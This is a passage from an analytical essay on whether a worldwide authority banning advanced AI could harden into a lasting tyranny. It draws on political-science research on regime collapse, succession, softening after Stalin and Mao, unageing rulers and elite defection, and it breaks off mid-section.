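A regime's risk of falling can also change over time. New rulers may be more vulnerable because, as Svolik suggests, they lack experience or have a weaker hold on power. A regime that survives its early years might become safer, until its ruler grows old and the succession problem begins. Assuming a constant risk averages the safe years with the dangerous ones.

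Rulers also learn from each other's mistakes. A dictator who has read about how Khrushchev was ousted can keep rivals from meeting without him, and a ruling party can study why the Soviet Union collapsed. Their opponents can learn too, so it isn't obvious whether this makes dictatorships more or less likely to fall. But using the period since 1946 to forecast the next thousand years means assuming that neither side will ever gain a lasting advantage, which seems about as doubtful as assuming that one will.

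Shocks can also hit many regimes at once. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988. Within a few years, five of them had ceased to exist, five more had become democracies and Afghanistan had descended into warlordism. The old regime survived in the other five. An estimate of the yearly risk of collapse made in 1985 from the communist regimes' own history would have been far too low for the next decade. A single world regime might face fewer such shocks, because its people would have no revolutions abroad to copy, but one shock could bring down the whole regime.

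The record is also too short to identify a very stable regime. The Kim dynasty's 76 years would be surprising if its yearly risk of ending were 5%, since only about 2% of such regimes would last that long. At a 1% risk, about 47% would, and at 0.07%, about 95% would. A regime with an even chance of lasting a millennium is therefore only about twice as likely to reach 76 years as one that will probably be gone within a century. The Kim dynasty's survival is even weaker evidence than this suggests, since people notice the dynasty because it has lasted.

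The first premise accurately describes what has usually happened, but it can't rule out an exceptional regime. Ruling one out would require explaining why succession, elite defection or false information would defeat even a regime that had prepared well for them.

### Two estimates of a lasting tyranny

On Econlib, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits that the question involves a lot of guesswork. 80,000 Hours quotes his conditional estimates. He lowers the chance to 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to use it as they like, and raises it to 10% if governments regulate it extensively. His estimate depends far more on the number of countries. The chance is 0.1% if that number doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one.

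These figures are Caplan's judgements, not the output of a model. For the conditional figures to average out at 5%, he can't think a single world government is more than about 20% likely. He must also think a world tyranny would be far more durable than past autocracies. If a world government were certain to become totalitarian, its yearly risk of ending would have to be about 0.14% for it to have a 25% chance of lasting a thousand years. That is 35 times lower than the average autocracy's risk since 1946. If it had only an even chance of becoming totalitarian, the risk would have to be 0.07%. Caplan expects such durability mainly because no freer countries would exist to demoralise the next generation of leaders. None of his four conditions is about AI.

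80,000 Hours uses a different method and gets a lower figure, about 0.3% over roughly the next century. It multiplies three estimates: a 25% chance that future technologies, "particularly AI", will make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself, a 25% chance that someone will then try, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. 80,000 Hours calls this calculation highly simplified and says it is pretty uncertain about all of the numbers. If the chance of success were 25% instead of 5%, the result would be about 1.6%.

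The two estimates are closer than they look, because a risk of 0.3% per century would come to about 3% over ten centuries. But 80,000 Hours and Caplan define the event differently and disagree about what makes it possible. 80,000 Hours sees a new technology as the first step, while Caplan thinks the critical step is the disappearance of other countries.

Neither estimate applies directly to a world that has banned advanced AI. A ban that worked would reduce the first factor in the 80,000 Hours calculation, but it could also increase the third. That factor is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, and an authority with worldwide powers might already have overcome that resistance. Caplan's estimate would depend mainly on whether countries remained independent under the authority. It would stay near 0.1% if the authority were an inspectorate set up by treaty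 among two hundred sovereign states, but would rise to 25% under a world government, even one that never built an AI.

### Miller's evolutionary objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, doubts that the idea of a permanent tyranny makes sense. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* he argues that no species that reproduces biologically could stay in one social condition for ever. Mutation, recombination and selection continue as long as people have children, so whatever traits bring reproductive success under the regime will spread. After enough generations, people's psychology would differ from the one the rulers' methods were designed for. The rulers would change too. Genetic chance and bad choices of spouse usually ruin a dictator's plans for a lasting dynasty within a few generations. Miller asks how humans could plausibly be kept under a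 global totalitarian system for more than a hundred generations.

A commenter called Jackson suggests several ways a dictatorship might last. The government could engineer people to be docile. It could sterilise the population and decide who has children, which would give it control over selection. A cure for ageing might let one dictator rule indefinitely. Or surveillance might improve faster than people's ability to resist, so that slow biological change would make no difference. Jackson compares this to multicellular organisms, which have kept their own cells from rebelling for several hundred million years. He doesn't find stable totalitarianism very plausible with present technology, but he worries that new inventions will favour central power more strongly.

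Miller replies that rulers would have little reason to carry out many of these schemes. With such technology, they could automate whatever they wanted done instead of breeding docile subjects. He gives a similar answer to a commenter who suggests that humans already run a permanent totalitarian state for farm animals. He says people will eventually find a way to grow meat without the animals. An AI that exploited humans would likewise find something more efficient, so the danger would be extinction rather than endless oppression.

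This reply is much weaker against a regime that has banned advanced AI. It couldn't automate nearly all of its work, so it would still need officials, soldiers and farmers, and would have an obvious motive to make them obedient. Genetic engineering and control over reproduction don't require advanced AI in principle, although human scientists might take a long time to make them work.

Other commenters suggest that an AI ruler could keep a regime constant because it would not evolve. Miller replies that an AI with fixed values would be brittle, and the people it oppressed would eventually find ways around it, as prey animals do with a predator that can't adapt. An AI that adapted could keep up with them, but its goals might change, and then the regime would not be permanent. One commenter objects that AI might develop too fast for human evolution to matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also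 try to avoid both problems by proposing ways to keep an AI's values fixed while it learns about the world. But a regime that obeyed its own ban would have human rulers, so Miller's point about unreliable heirs would fully apply.

His objection has two limits. First, evolution favours whatever leads to more surviving children, and under a tyranny that might be obedience. If the police kept killing or imprisoning rebels before they had families, selection could make the population easier to rule. Second, Miller asks how a regime could survive a hundred generations, which is about 2,500 years. A regime could meet Caplan's definition some 1,500 years before that.

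Commenters also disagree about how much a regime can change and still count as the same one. Miller thinks fears of a permanent tyranny often start from a picture of China with better AI. He points out that the Chinese Communist Party has changed its policies dramatically from decade to decade, from Mao's economic controls and the Cultural Revolution to Deng's liberalisation and Xi Jinping's nationalism. Another commenter replies that the party's claim to unlimited power never changed, and that its adaptations came with famines, purges and labour camps. They are partly talking about different things, since Miller is describing what the party did with its power and his critic is pointing out that it kept it. A tyranny could therefore last for centuries without preserving its founder's aims, provided each generation of rulers wanted to hold on to power for its own reasons.

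## Succession

A tyranny that lasts for centuries has to survive every change of ruler. Contenders for power can fight, causing the state to collapse or fall to its opponents. Or the regime can survive under a new ruler who softens it, as happened after Stalin and Mao. These two risks need separate treatment, because a remedy for one may not help with the other, or may make it worse.

### The crown-prince problem

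A dictator who names a successor gives that person a motive to seize power early, and the status of heir helps him gather the allies he would need. The political scientist John Herz described this as the crown-prince problem in 1952. If the dictator names nobody, his generals and ministers have less reason to stay loyal as he ages, because they can no longer count on him to keep rewarding them. They foresee a fight over his office and prepare for it, and one of them may try to take power before he dies. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem, since most of the elite want to preserve the regime but can't unless they agree on a leader.

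In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, deals with both dangers because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait.

An example with invented numbers shows why the heir's age matters. Suppose a ruler of 60 can expect to live another 15 years. His brother is 50 and can expect another 24, so he would get about nine years in power if he waited. If a plot has an even chance of success and failure means death, plotting now would give him 12 years on average, which is better than waiting. A son of 38 who can expect another 35 years would get 20 by waiting and an average of 17.5 by plotting, so waiting is better for him as long as he is sure to inherit. If he sees a one-in-five chance that his father will pass him over, waiting gives him an average of only 16 years, and plotting becomes the better choice.

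An automatic rule of succession is safer for a ruler than the freedom to choose a successor. Peter the Great gave Russian tsars the legal right to choose their successors, and Montesquieu blamed this law for making the throne unstable.

### When a dictator dies in office

Since the Second World War, few regimes have fallen soon after a dictator died in office, even though these incentives suggest that every handover should be dangerous. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that most changes of leader create an opening for a change of regime, but that a death in office doesn't. They studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime survived through the following year in 87% of these cases, so about ten of the 79 regimes fell. After all other kinds of exit combined, the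 regime lasted the year in only 43% of cases.

The comparison with 43% makes natural deaths look safer than they are, because the other exits include civil wars and foreign interventions, which often aim to destroy the regime. A fairer baseline is the risk of collapse in an ordinary year, which has been roughly 5% for autocracies since 1946. The period from a death to the end of the following year lasts one to two years, so about 5% to 10% of regimes would have fallen anyway. On this rough comparison, the ruler's death adds three to eight percentage points to the risk.

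Frantz attributes the calm after a dictator's death to the people left behind, who have a strong interest in carrying on as before. Even personalist dictatorships, which ought to be the hardest to pass on, survive the leader's death about 80% of the time, according to a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

However, counting from the day of death probably understates the danger. The crown-prince problem implies that an heir or rival will try to take power while the ruler is still alive. If he succeeds, the ruler's exit is recorded as a coup, and one of the worst handovers is left out of the count of natural deaths. Rulers who die in office also tend to have already dealt with their rivals. The 87% therefore describes regimes that survived the ruler's old age, and the figure for all regimes with an ageing ruler is probably lower.

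Even an 87% chance of surviving each handover would be far too low for lock-in. If each ruler reigned for 20 years, a regime would go through five handovers in a century and fifty in a thousand years. It would have about a 50% chance of surviving the century and about one chance in a thousand of surviving the millennium. To have an even chance of surviving all fifty handovers, it would have to cut the risk at each one from 13% to about 1.4%.

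Assassinations don't give the elite time to prepare, as natural deaths often do, and they also come closer to a controlled experiment. *Hit or Miss* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares assassination attempts that killed a world leader with those that failed, from 1875 to 2004. Whether a bullet kills is often a matter of luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. The paper finds that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, and that on average these moves lasted.

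This is compatible with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's findings, because a country can become more democratic while the same party stays in power, and a 13-point difference means that most assassinations had no such effect. Failed attempts may also account for part of the difference, if dictators who survive them become more repressive. Still, Jones and Olken provide the best evidence that an autocracy's direction depends partly on who is in charge, which matters for whether the regime softens as well as whether it breaks down.

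### European monarchies from 1000 to 1800

Monarchies provide a much longer record than modern dictatorships, and they usually had open rules of succession. Kokkonen and Sundell assembled data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states. Some states practised primogeniture. In others, including the Holy Roman Empire, the elite elected the monarch, usually from a royal family. Elsewhere, mainly in Slavic countries such as early Poland, the ruler's eldest brother inherited before any of his sons.

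Kokkonen and Sundell count a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The last column of the table is the share deposed divided by the average reign, which gives a rough yearly risk of being deposed.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor | Rough yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
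| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years | 0.7% |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years | 4% |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years | 6% |

Tullock's argument predicts this pattern for primogeniture. Where brothers inherited, the heir was on average less than ten years younger than the ruler, so he could not wait long to take the throne. Elected monarchs had no crown prince to fear, but nobody could be sure who would succeed them.

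The averages probably exaggerate the benefit, because primogeniture spread during centuries in which killing a king was becoming rarer anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell cite figures from the criminologist Manuel Eisner, who found 1.1 murders per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. They control for trends over time, the spread of parliaments and threats from abroad, and they also run models that rely only on changes in the succession rule within the same state. They still conclude that primogeniture substantially lowered the risk.

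One coding choice might favour this result. A new succession law counts only if it produced at least one successor who kept the throne for a year, so a state that introduced primogeniture and immediately fell into a war over the crown would not be counted as having adopted it. The same test applies to the other rules, though, so it isn't clear how much it helps primogeniture in particular.

*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) covers 28 states over 800 years and concentrates on natural deaths, because rivals could not choose when those happened. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. Wars of succession became far less common when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. The calm successions that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found after 1946 are therefore not a general feature of autocracy. Medieval elites also had good reasons to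 preserve the existing order, but they often fought when there was no settled rule for choosing a successor.

Relatives other than the heir also helped monarchs stay in power. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) finds that in 27 European monarchies, female relatives made deposition less likely both by family members and by outsiders, while male relatives mainly deterred outsiders. Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, compares more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe over the same eight centuries and rejects the view that European rulers were exceptionally stable. He looks to marriage and inheritance customs to explain long reigns, whereas earlier scholars concentrated on formal political institutions.

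Under primogeniture, the heir might be a child or a fool. Election and brother succession more often produced adults ready for battle, as Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* points out. A world authority would have no foreign armies to fight, so a weak heir would be less dangerous to it than to a medieval kingdom, though he would still face rivals at home.

By 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or, like Poland, fallen to foreign enemies. But a 0.7% yearly risk of a king being deposed is still ten times the 0.07% yearly risk of collapse that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years. Monarchies often survived these depositions, though, because rebels crowned one of the king's relatives. Primogeniture settled who would be king, but it couldn't help once people no longer wanted one, and most of these monarchies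 later fell or gave up real power to parliaments.

### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

A dictator who isn't a king can still leave power to his son. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) examined 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War. Where no party had chosen rulers before, the elite accepted the ruler's son as heir, apparently because they feared an open power struggle more than the son's rule. The Somozas in Nicaragua and the Duvaliers in Haiti passed on power this way. If the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from the party too.

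Brownlee's finding implies that an AI-prevention authority that starts as a treaty organisation is unlikely to solve the problem of succession through heredity. Such a body would have appointed several heads by an established procedure before anyone captured it, so its senior officials would already know how to choose someone other than the ruler's son. A world ruler who built his authority from nothing would find it easier to start a dynasty.

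Other regimes write down how the next leader takes over. Frantz and Stein (2016), in *Countering Coups*, ask why a dictator would agree to such rules when they might regulate his own removal. They find that the rules protect him from coups. An ambitious minister who expects promotion has less reason to plot, and plotters find it harder to recruit him. This protection could be valuable, because coups account for about a third of all exits from power in autocracies, a figure that *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* takes from Frantz and Stein. (Svolik's 68% covers only non-constitutional exits.)

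A succession rule can satisfy only people who want to lead the existing regime. Plotters who want to remove the whole ruling group gain nothing by waiting their turn, and they seem to be responsible for more than 60% of coup attempts.

A rule also has to bind the ruler. Tanzania and Guinea once had similar-looking parties and legislatures, but very different limits on their presidents. The rules worked only where other people had enough power to make the president obey, for instance because they held important ministries and he could not easily dismiss them. Leaders who try to escape these limits often succeed. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* counts 106 attempted "autocoups", in which a sitting leader illegally extends his power or his time in office, between 1945 and 2020. Of these, 86 succeeded.

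China shows that a ruler may not even need to break the law to escape a term limit. The constitution of 1982, adopted under Deng, limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to two to remove the limit, and Xi Jinping began a third term as president in 2023. The presidency carries little power. The ruler's authority comes from leading the party and the armed forces, and neither post had a formal limit of this kind. But the limit on the presidency supported an expectation that the top leader would step down after about ten years, which gave younger politicians an incentive to wait. Removing the limit took away that incentive, which by Frantz and Stein's reasoning should have made plotting more attractive. But potential plotters would also have had to judge whether they could overthrow a man strong enough to change the constitution.

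### Successors who soften the regime

Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* gives the fullest argument that softening under a new ruler is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Khrushchev, who won the contest to replace Stalin, kept the basic structure of Stalin's state. But he killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers, readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the party and let dissident writers such as Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn publish some of their work. The party admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised its most committed members.

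The colleagues who removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes but didn't bring back mass murder. As they aged, they had more trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead the country. In 1985 they appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union disintegrated. China softened faster. After Mao died in 1976, Deng won a brief power struggle, made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life, and in effect privatised farming.

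Caplan argues that the two systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He also thinks the softening was avoidable, since the Soviet leadership could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have killed every suspected reformer, including Deng. Caplan (2010) claims more bluntly on his blog that Stalin in Gorbachev's position would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

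Caplan argues that people who rose to the top of such a system lost faith in it mainly because free countries existed alongside it. People in those countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A totalitarian regime could keep its future leaders from losing faith by cutting them off from the world, as communist Albania did. But it would then be unable to borrow foreign ideas and would fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves.

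A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Its elite would have no direct evidence that people could live better, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

Gorbachev fits this explanation well. The New York Review of Books describes him as a leader born after the revolution who came to power and found that his country had lost a sixty-year competition with the West. The Soviet Union would not have been in that competition if there had been no West.

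Khrushchev fits this explanation less well. The first large release of Soviet prisoners came within weeks of Stalin's death, which is very early for a change of heart caused by foreign travel. Stalin's colleagues also had a more immediate reason to stop the killing, since he had executed many senior communists and they might have been next. Caplan himself allows that perhaps nobody could have foreseen Khrushchev's break with Stalinism. If fear of another purge caused that break, a regime can soften without free countries nearby, and a world government might soften for the same reason.

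A reader's comment that Caplan discusses on Econlib suggests another reason a dictator's successors may be milder, and it would apply in a world government. A ruthless dictator eliminates anyone nearly as ruthless as himself because they could replace him, so the people who outlive him are milder. If this is right, Caplan's advice to choose a hard-line successor conflicts with the dictator's own safety, since the ideal successor is also the greatest threat to him. A son may be an exception, because his father has less reason to fear him. But another reader doubted that dynasties select well for effective brutality, and heredity gives a ruler only a few candidates.

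The historian Joseph Torigian challenges the usual picture of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. He discusses his book about them, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023). If the three things in the book's title decided the outcome, then nobody chose Khrushchev or Deng for his moderate policies, and a rule that only hard-liners could compete might not have kept them out. The softening of both regimes would also have been partly luck, since a harsher man with more prestige or better contacts in the army could have won.

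Totalitarian regimes have had very few handovers of power, and not all of them led to softening. Lenin's death led to Stalin, who was worse. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without giving up totalitarian control. Softening can also be reversed. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in an interview published by the Kellogg Institute that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarianism, although his interviewer invites listeners to consider whether he goes too far. If he is right, Deng's reforms eased repression for a few decades, but the party kept the means to restore it.

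Nobody can estimate the chance of softening at a handover from so few cases, but for a regime to remain totalitarian for a thousand years, that chance would have to be tiny. With fifty handovers and a one-in-ten chance of softening at each, only about one regime in 200 would get through them all. Many of the others might later harden again. People living under such a regime could expect long periods of both kinds of rule. That would still be terrible, but it would not be the unbroken tyranny that critics of a ban fear.

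### A ruler who does not age

A ruler who never aged might never need a successor. Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao faced no serious threats from inside their regimes and ruled until they died, and he thinks both would still be in power with perfect medicine. 80,000 Hours (2018) reports that Caplan gave an 80% chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia, and that Anders Sandberg disagreed.

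Sandberg used a database of political leaders to build a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor, such as age, multiplies a ruler's risk of losing power at a given moment. He then calculated what would happen if rulers did not age, which is the source of the four extra years that Finnveden and colleagues cite. The actual average reign is around twelve years.

The gain is small because most dictatorships end for reasons other than the ruler's old age. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of his competitors and later slowly rises again, and ageing explains only part of that rise. Sandberg says that relatively few dictators die of natural causes, and that most are removed by ambitious people around them who tire of waiting. The crown-prince problem suggests that this danger would grow if rulers stopped ageing.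 An heir who can expect to outlive the ruler can wait for power, but if the ruler will never die of old age, an ambitious heir can gain power only by removing him.

Lengthening the average reign from 12 years to 16 would do little to help a regime survive. It would still go through about 63 handovers in a thousand years, down from 83.

But a few rulers might account for most of the average gain. Suppose one dictator in 250 would rule for an extra thousand years if he did not age, and the other 249 would gain nothing. The average gain would still be four years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted 55 dictators in 2016. If each of those posts changed hands every twelve years, the world would get a thousand-year dictator about once every 55 years. Sandberg's data can't rule this out, because no dictator has lived long enough to show how likely he would be to lose power after two centuries of rule.

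Evidence on long-serving rulers strengthens this objection. The researcher interviewed by Meduza says personalist leaders may fall to a coup in their early years, but after 20 years in office, death becomes the main way they leave. Ageing therefore matters most for the rulers who have proved hardest to remove.

Sandberg and Caplan could both be right, since one is describing an average dictator and the other an exceptional one. If unageing dictators ruled for 16 years on average and faced a constant risk of losing power, fewer than 2% would last the 65 years from Stalin's death to the 2018 interview. Caplan's 80% chance of Stalin lasting that long implies a yearly risk of about 0.34%, which would still give Stalin only about a 3% chance of ruling for a thousand years. To get from a very long dictatorship to lock-in, Caplan would need Stalin to become even safer over time or to have equally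 secure successors.

Both figures deserve caution. Sandberg called his analysis a small model he had been playing around with, and he gave its result in conversation, without a margin of error. Caplan's 80% is a personal judgement about a single case.

Ordinary medicine may already be keeping dictators in power for longer. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He tests three explanations, and finds more support for medical progress and better strategies for holding on to power than for the third, that dictators are older when they take over. He also concludes that ageing dictators bring lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

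### What the remedies without AI can do

An AI that carried on a dead ruler's aims would directly prevent the regime from softening. The older remedies mostly make the handover more orderly. The table gives separate judgements of how well each remedy prevents breakdown and softening.

| Remedy | Against breakdown | Against softening |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Good, if there is a suitable heir | Weak, since a ruler can't choose his son's character |
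| A named heir | Mixed, since he unites the elite but may strike early | Moderate, until the heir takes over |
| Term limits | Good while the ruler obeys them | Poor, since they multiply handovers |
| Collective leadership | Fairly good, if it has a settled way to choose a leader | Moderate, while most of the group are believers |

The best evidence is for hereditary succession, though nearly all of it concerns depositions and civil wars. A son has good reason to keep the dynasty in power, but he might decide that a milder government than his father's would be safer for his family or more pleasant to run.

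Naming an heir lets a ruler look for someone who shares his beliefs. But every ambitious official has a reason to appear to share them, and the ruler will be dead before anyone can tell whether his heir was sincere. Caplan thinks hidden sceptics inside the party are the real threat to a totalitarian regime, and he doubts that better surveillance would expose them. He suggests that brain scans might one day do so, or that a regime might bar people genetically inclined to think independently from joining the party. In principle, these methods would not require advanced AI, but neither works well enough today to pick a successor. A ruler who used one would also have to trust the scientists who ran the tests.

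Term limits make each handover more predictable. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party replaced its president every six years and stayed in power for about seven decades. But term limits also make handovers more frequent. A regime that changed its ruler every ten years would go through a hundred handovers in a thousand years, and to have an even chance of surviving them all, it would have to keep the risk at each one below 0.7%. Each new ruler could also be a reformer, so a totalitarian regime that adopted term limits would accept a greater risk of softening in exchange for a lower risk of a coup.

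Collective leadership does best overall on the two problems. A party committee outlives any one member, and it can remove a leader who goes too far, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. Its weakness is that its members are gradually replaced by people who never knew the founders and may not share their beliefs. The committee that chose Gorbachev could have chosen someone else. A world government might slow this loss of belief, because its younger members would have no free countries to visit, but they would still have the older motive for change, which is the fear of dying in the next purge.

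Combining hereditary succession with selection by committee can undo the advantages of each. A committee might choose the ablest or most loyal of a ruler's sons, hoping to get both a dynasty and a competent leader. Medieval elites did much the same when they elected kings from a single royal family. Limiting the candidates to one family didn't settle which of them would win, so the uncertainty that primogeniture removes remained.

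## Defection by the regime's own elites

A committee that can choose a ruler can usually remove him. So can the army, the secret police and the bodyguards, because a dictator relies on other people to arrest his rivals, collect taxes and guard him while he sleeps. If enough of them stop obeying at the same time, or start obeying somebody else, he loses power. In this way, insiders removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008.

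Svolik separates the problem of sharing power with the elite from the problem of controlling the population. Both problems involve the army, because a ruler may need soldiers to put down a revolt, and soldiers are also the people best able to overthrow him.

### Why allies can check a ruler, and when they can't

A ruler's allies expect something in return for their support, such as money, posts or a say in policy. Nobody can enforce this bargain for them, since a court strong enough to do so would limit the ruler's own power. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that the allies can therefore punish a ruler who cheats them only by joining a revolt in favour of someone else.

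In their model, the share of allies who must defect to remove the ruler depends on how much power he holds himself. Suppose governing requires 60% of the power in the country, counted in soldiers, money and local influence. The ruler and his allies together hold 60%, and outsiders hold the other 40%. A challenger who recruited every outsider would still need allies who hold another 20% of the country's power. If the ruler personally controls 10%, his allies hold 50%, and two in five of them would have to defect. If he controls 30%, his allies hold 30%, and two in three would have to. At 40%, he would lose power only if every ally defected, and above that no coalition could govern without him.

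A ruler's allies become less able to threaten revolt as he gathers power, although that is when they most need the threat. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the allies can still threaten a coup, from established ones, where the ruler has grown too strong for them to do so.

The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, fits this account. According to Boix and Svolik, it generally followed formal rules on membership and procedure until the purges of 1936–38. After that, the formal rules hardly changed, but Stalin made the important decisions with four to eight men he picked himself, often late at night and without any record. His associates regained some independence during the Second World War, and he attacked them once it was over. When his health failed and he spent more time away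 from Moscow, they began to meet regularly without him, 39 times in 1950 and 42 times in 1952. Those meetings laid the foundation for collective leadership after his death. Stalin had escaped the threat from his allies without AI, but he couldn't pass his personal power to a successor.

Allies also struggle to tell whether a ruler is cheating them, because he knows how much money the government has and they may not. If he pays them nothing and blames a bad harvest, they have to threaten revolt whether or not he is telling the truth. Otherwise he would always claim that times were bad. If one year in five is bad and half of the resulting revolts succeed, even an honest ruler has a 10% chance of losing power each year. A council that sees the accounts removes this danger, but only while the allies could still overthrow a ruler who ignored it.

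### What loyalty costs

Suppose a ruler's ally thinks a coup would succeed with probability 0.2. He would gain 100 if it succeeded and lose 10 if it failed, so joining is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 to him on average. To keep him, the ruler must make loyalty worth at least 12 to him. Keeping five such allies therefore requires the ruler to provide benefits worth at least 60 in total.

A ruler can use threats instead of payments to keep elites from joining a plot. If a failed plotter lost 25 instead of 10, joining would be worth nothing on average, and the ruler wouldn't have to pay for loyalty. Boix and Svolik also find that rewards and punishments can substitute for each other. A ruler can instead make coups less likely to succeed. If the chance of success falls to one in eleven, joining is worth nothing on average even with the original penalty of 10.

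The example assumes that a loyal ally keeps his reward whatever happens, but he would probably lose it if the coup succeeded without him. If so, he has only a four-in-five chance of keeping it, so the ruler has to promise him 15, and the total promised to five allies rises to 75.

A more serious omission is that the allies have to coordinate, because each one's chance of success depends on what the others do. Suppose three of the five must act together. An ally who is sure that nobody else will join expects to lose 10, so he stays loyal even if the ruler offers him nothing. An ally who is sure that everyone else will join expects to gain 100, so the ruler would have to offer more than that to keep him. The same payoffs can therefore lead everyone to stay loyal or everyone to revolt, depending on what they expect of each other. This is why plotters often try to seize broadcasting stations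 early, and why a nervous ruler worries when his generals socialize.

Boix and Svolik get a single prediction by assuming that each ally privately hears a slightly different version of the challenger's offer. An ally then joins the revolt if the offer seems to exceed ρ(b + r), where ρ is the share of allies needed for success, b is what the ruler pays and r is the punishment for a failed revolt. With b at 12 and r at 10, the offer must exceed 8.8 if two in five allies have to defect, but 14.7 if two in three do. A stronger ruler, who can be overthrown only if more allies defect, can therefore pay them less. The thresholds here aren't directly comparable with the 100 above, because rebels in this model receive the challenger's offer even if they fail, minus the punishment.

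### Purges and rival armies

A ruler can kill or dismiss anyone who looks capable of leading a revolt. Purges break up networks of possible plotters, but they also make loyalty less attractive, because a loyal ally may be the next victim. Suppose an ally sees a one-in-ten chance of being purged even if he stays loyal, in which case he would lose his reward and a further 50. If coups looked as promising as before, the reward needed to keep him loyal would rise from 12 to almost 19. If the purge also halved a coup's chance of success, the reward needed would fall to about 7. Purges can therefore reduce the reward a ruler must offer his allies, provided that they disrupt plots.

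Purging elites also deprives a regime of skilled people. Stalin's purge of the army in 1937–38 removed most of its senior commanders, and the Red Army then fought badly against much smaller Finland.

Many rulers set up a presidential guard, militarised police or a militia outside the army's command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) uses new data on security forces and sixteen case studies, and finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this. She finds that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, more than by making it hard for separate forces to plot together. Members of a privileged guard, for example, could lose their status under a new ruler.

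But rival forces don't stop officers from attempting coups. In an interview, Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says these forces can provoke attempts by angering the army, and make an attempt more likely to become a civil war. Her book finds that creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, according to The Strategy Bridge's review, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Suppose officers attempt a coup in 4% of years and half of the attempts succeed. If a new guard halves their chance of success but they try twice as often, the ruler is no safer, because the chance of a successful coup is still 2% a year. Another reviewer of the book, writing for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had researched counterbalancing separately and was unimpressed by it as a way to prevent coups.

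Rulers can also dilute a plot by bringing new people into the inner circle, which *Institutions as Signals* describes as a deliberate strategy. If five members of a coalition of ten are secretly plotting, one more defector gives them a majority. If the ruler adds four newcomers whom the plotters don't know how to approach, they need three more defectors for a majority. But the ruler must then reward four more people, who may not be loyal.

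### Parties that reward long service

Paying potential rivals as the need arises is an unreliable way for a ruler to keep them loyal. Magaloni (2008) points out in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a rival who is too weak to rebel can't make the ruler keep his promises, while one who is strong enough can take the money and rebel anyway. An ambitious official therefore does better by building his own following than by being loyal.

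A ruling party can solve this by offering a career. In the earlier example, posts that pay 2 a year for ten years are worth slightly more than the 12 that a coup offers, even if the official discounts the future by 10% a year. But he has to believe that the posts will come, and Magaloni argues that he will only if the ruler lets the party decide on appointments and everyone expects the party to last. Heavy purging destroys that belief, so a ruler can't easily combine the two remedies.

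According to Magaloni, the political scientist Barbara Geddes had earlier argued that party regimes last because every faction does better if the party stays united than if it splits. In a later paper, *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009), Geddes argues that professional armies can play a similar role because their commanders can credibly promise to support a ruler who shares power with the officer corps and threaten to remove one who doesn't.

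Magaloni's data cover autocracies from 1950 to 2000. A hegemonic-party regime lets other parties into parliament but keeps power for its own party. The last column of the table is the yearly figure raised to the tenth power.

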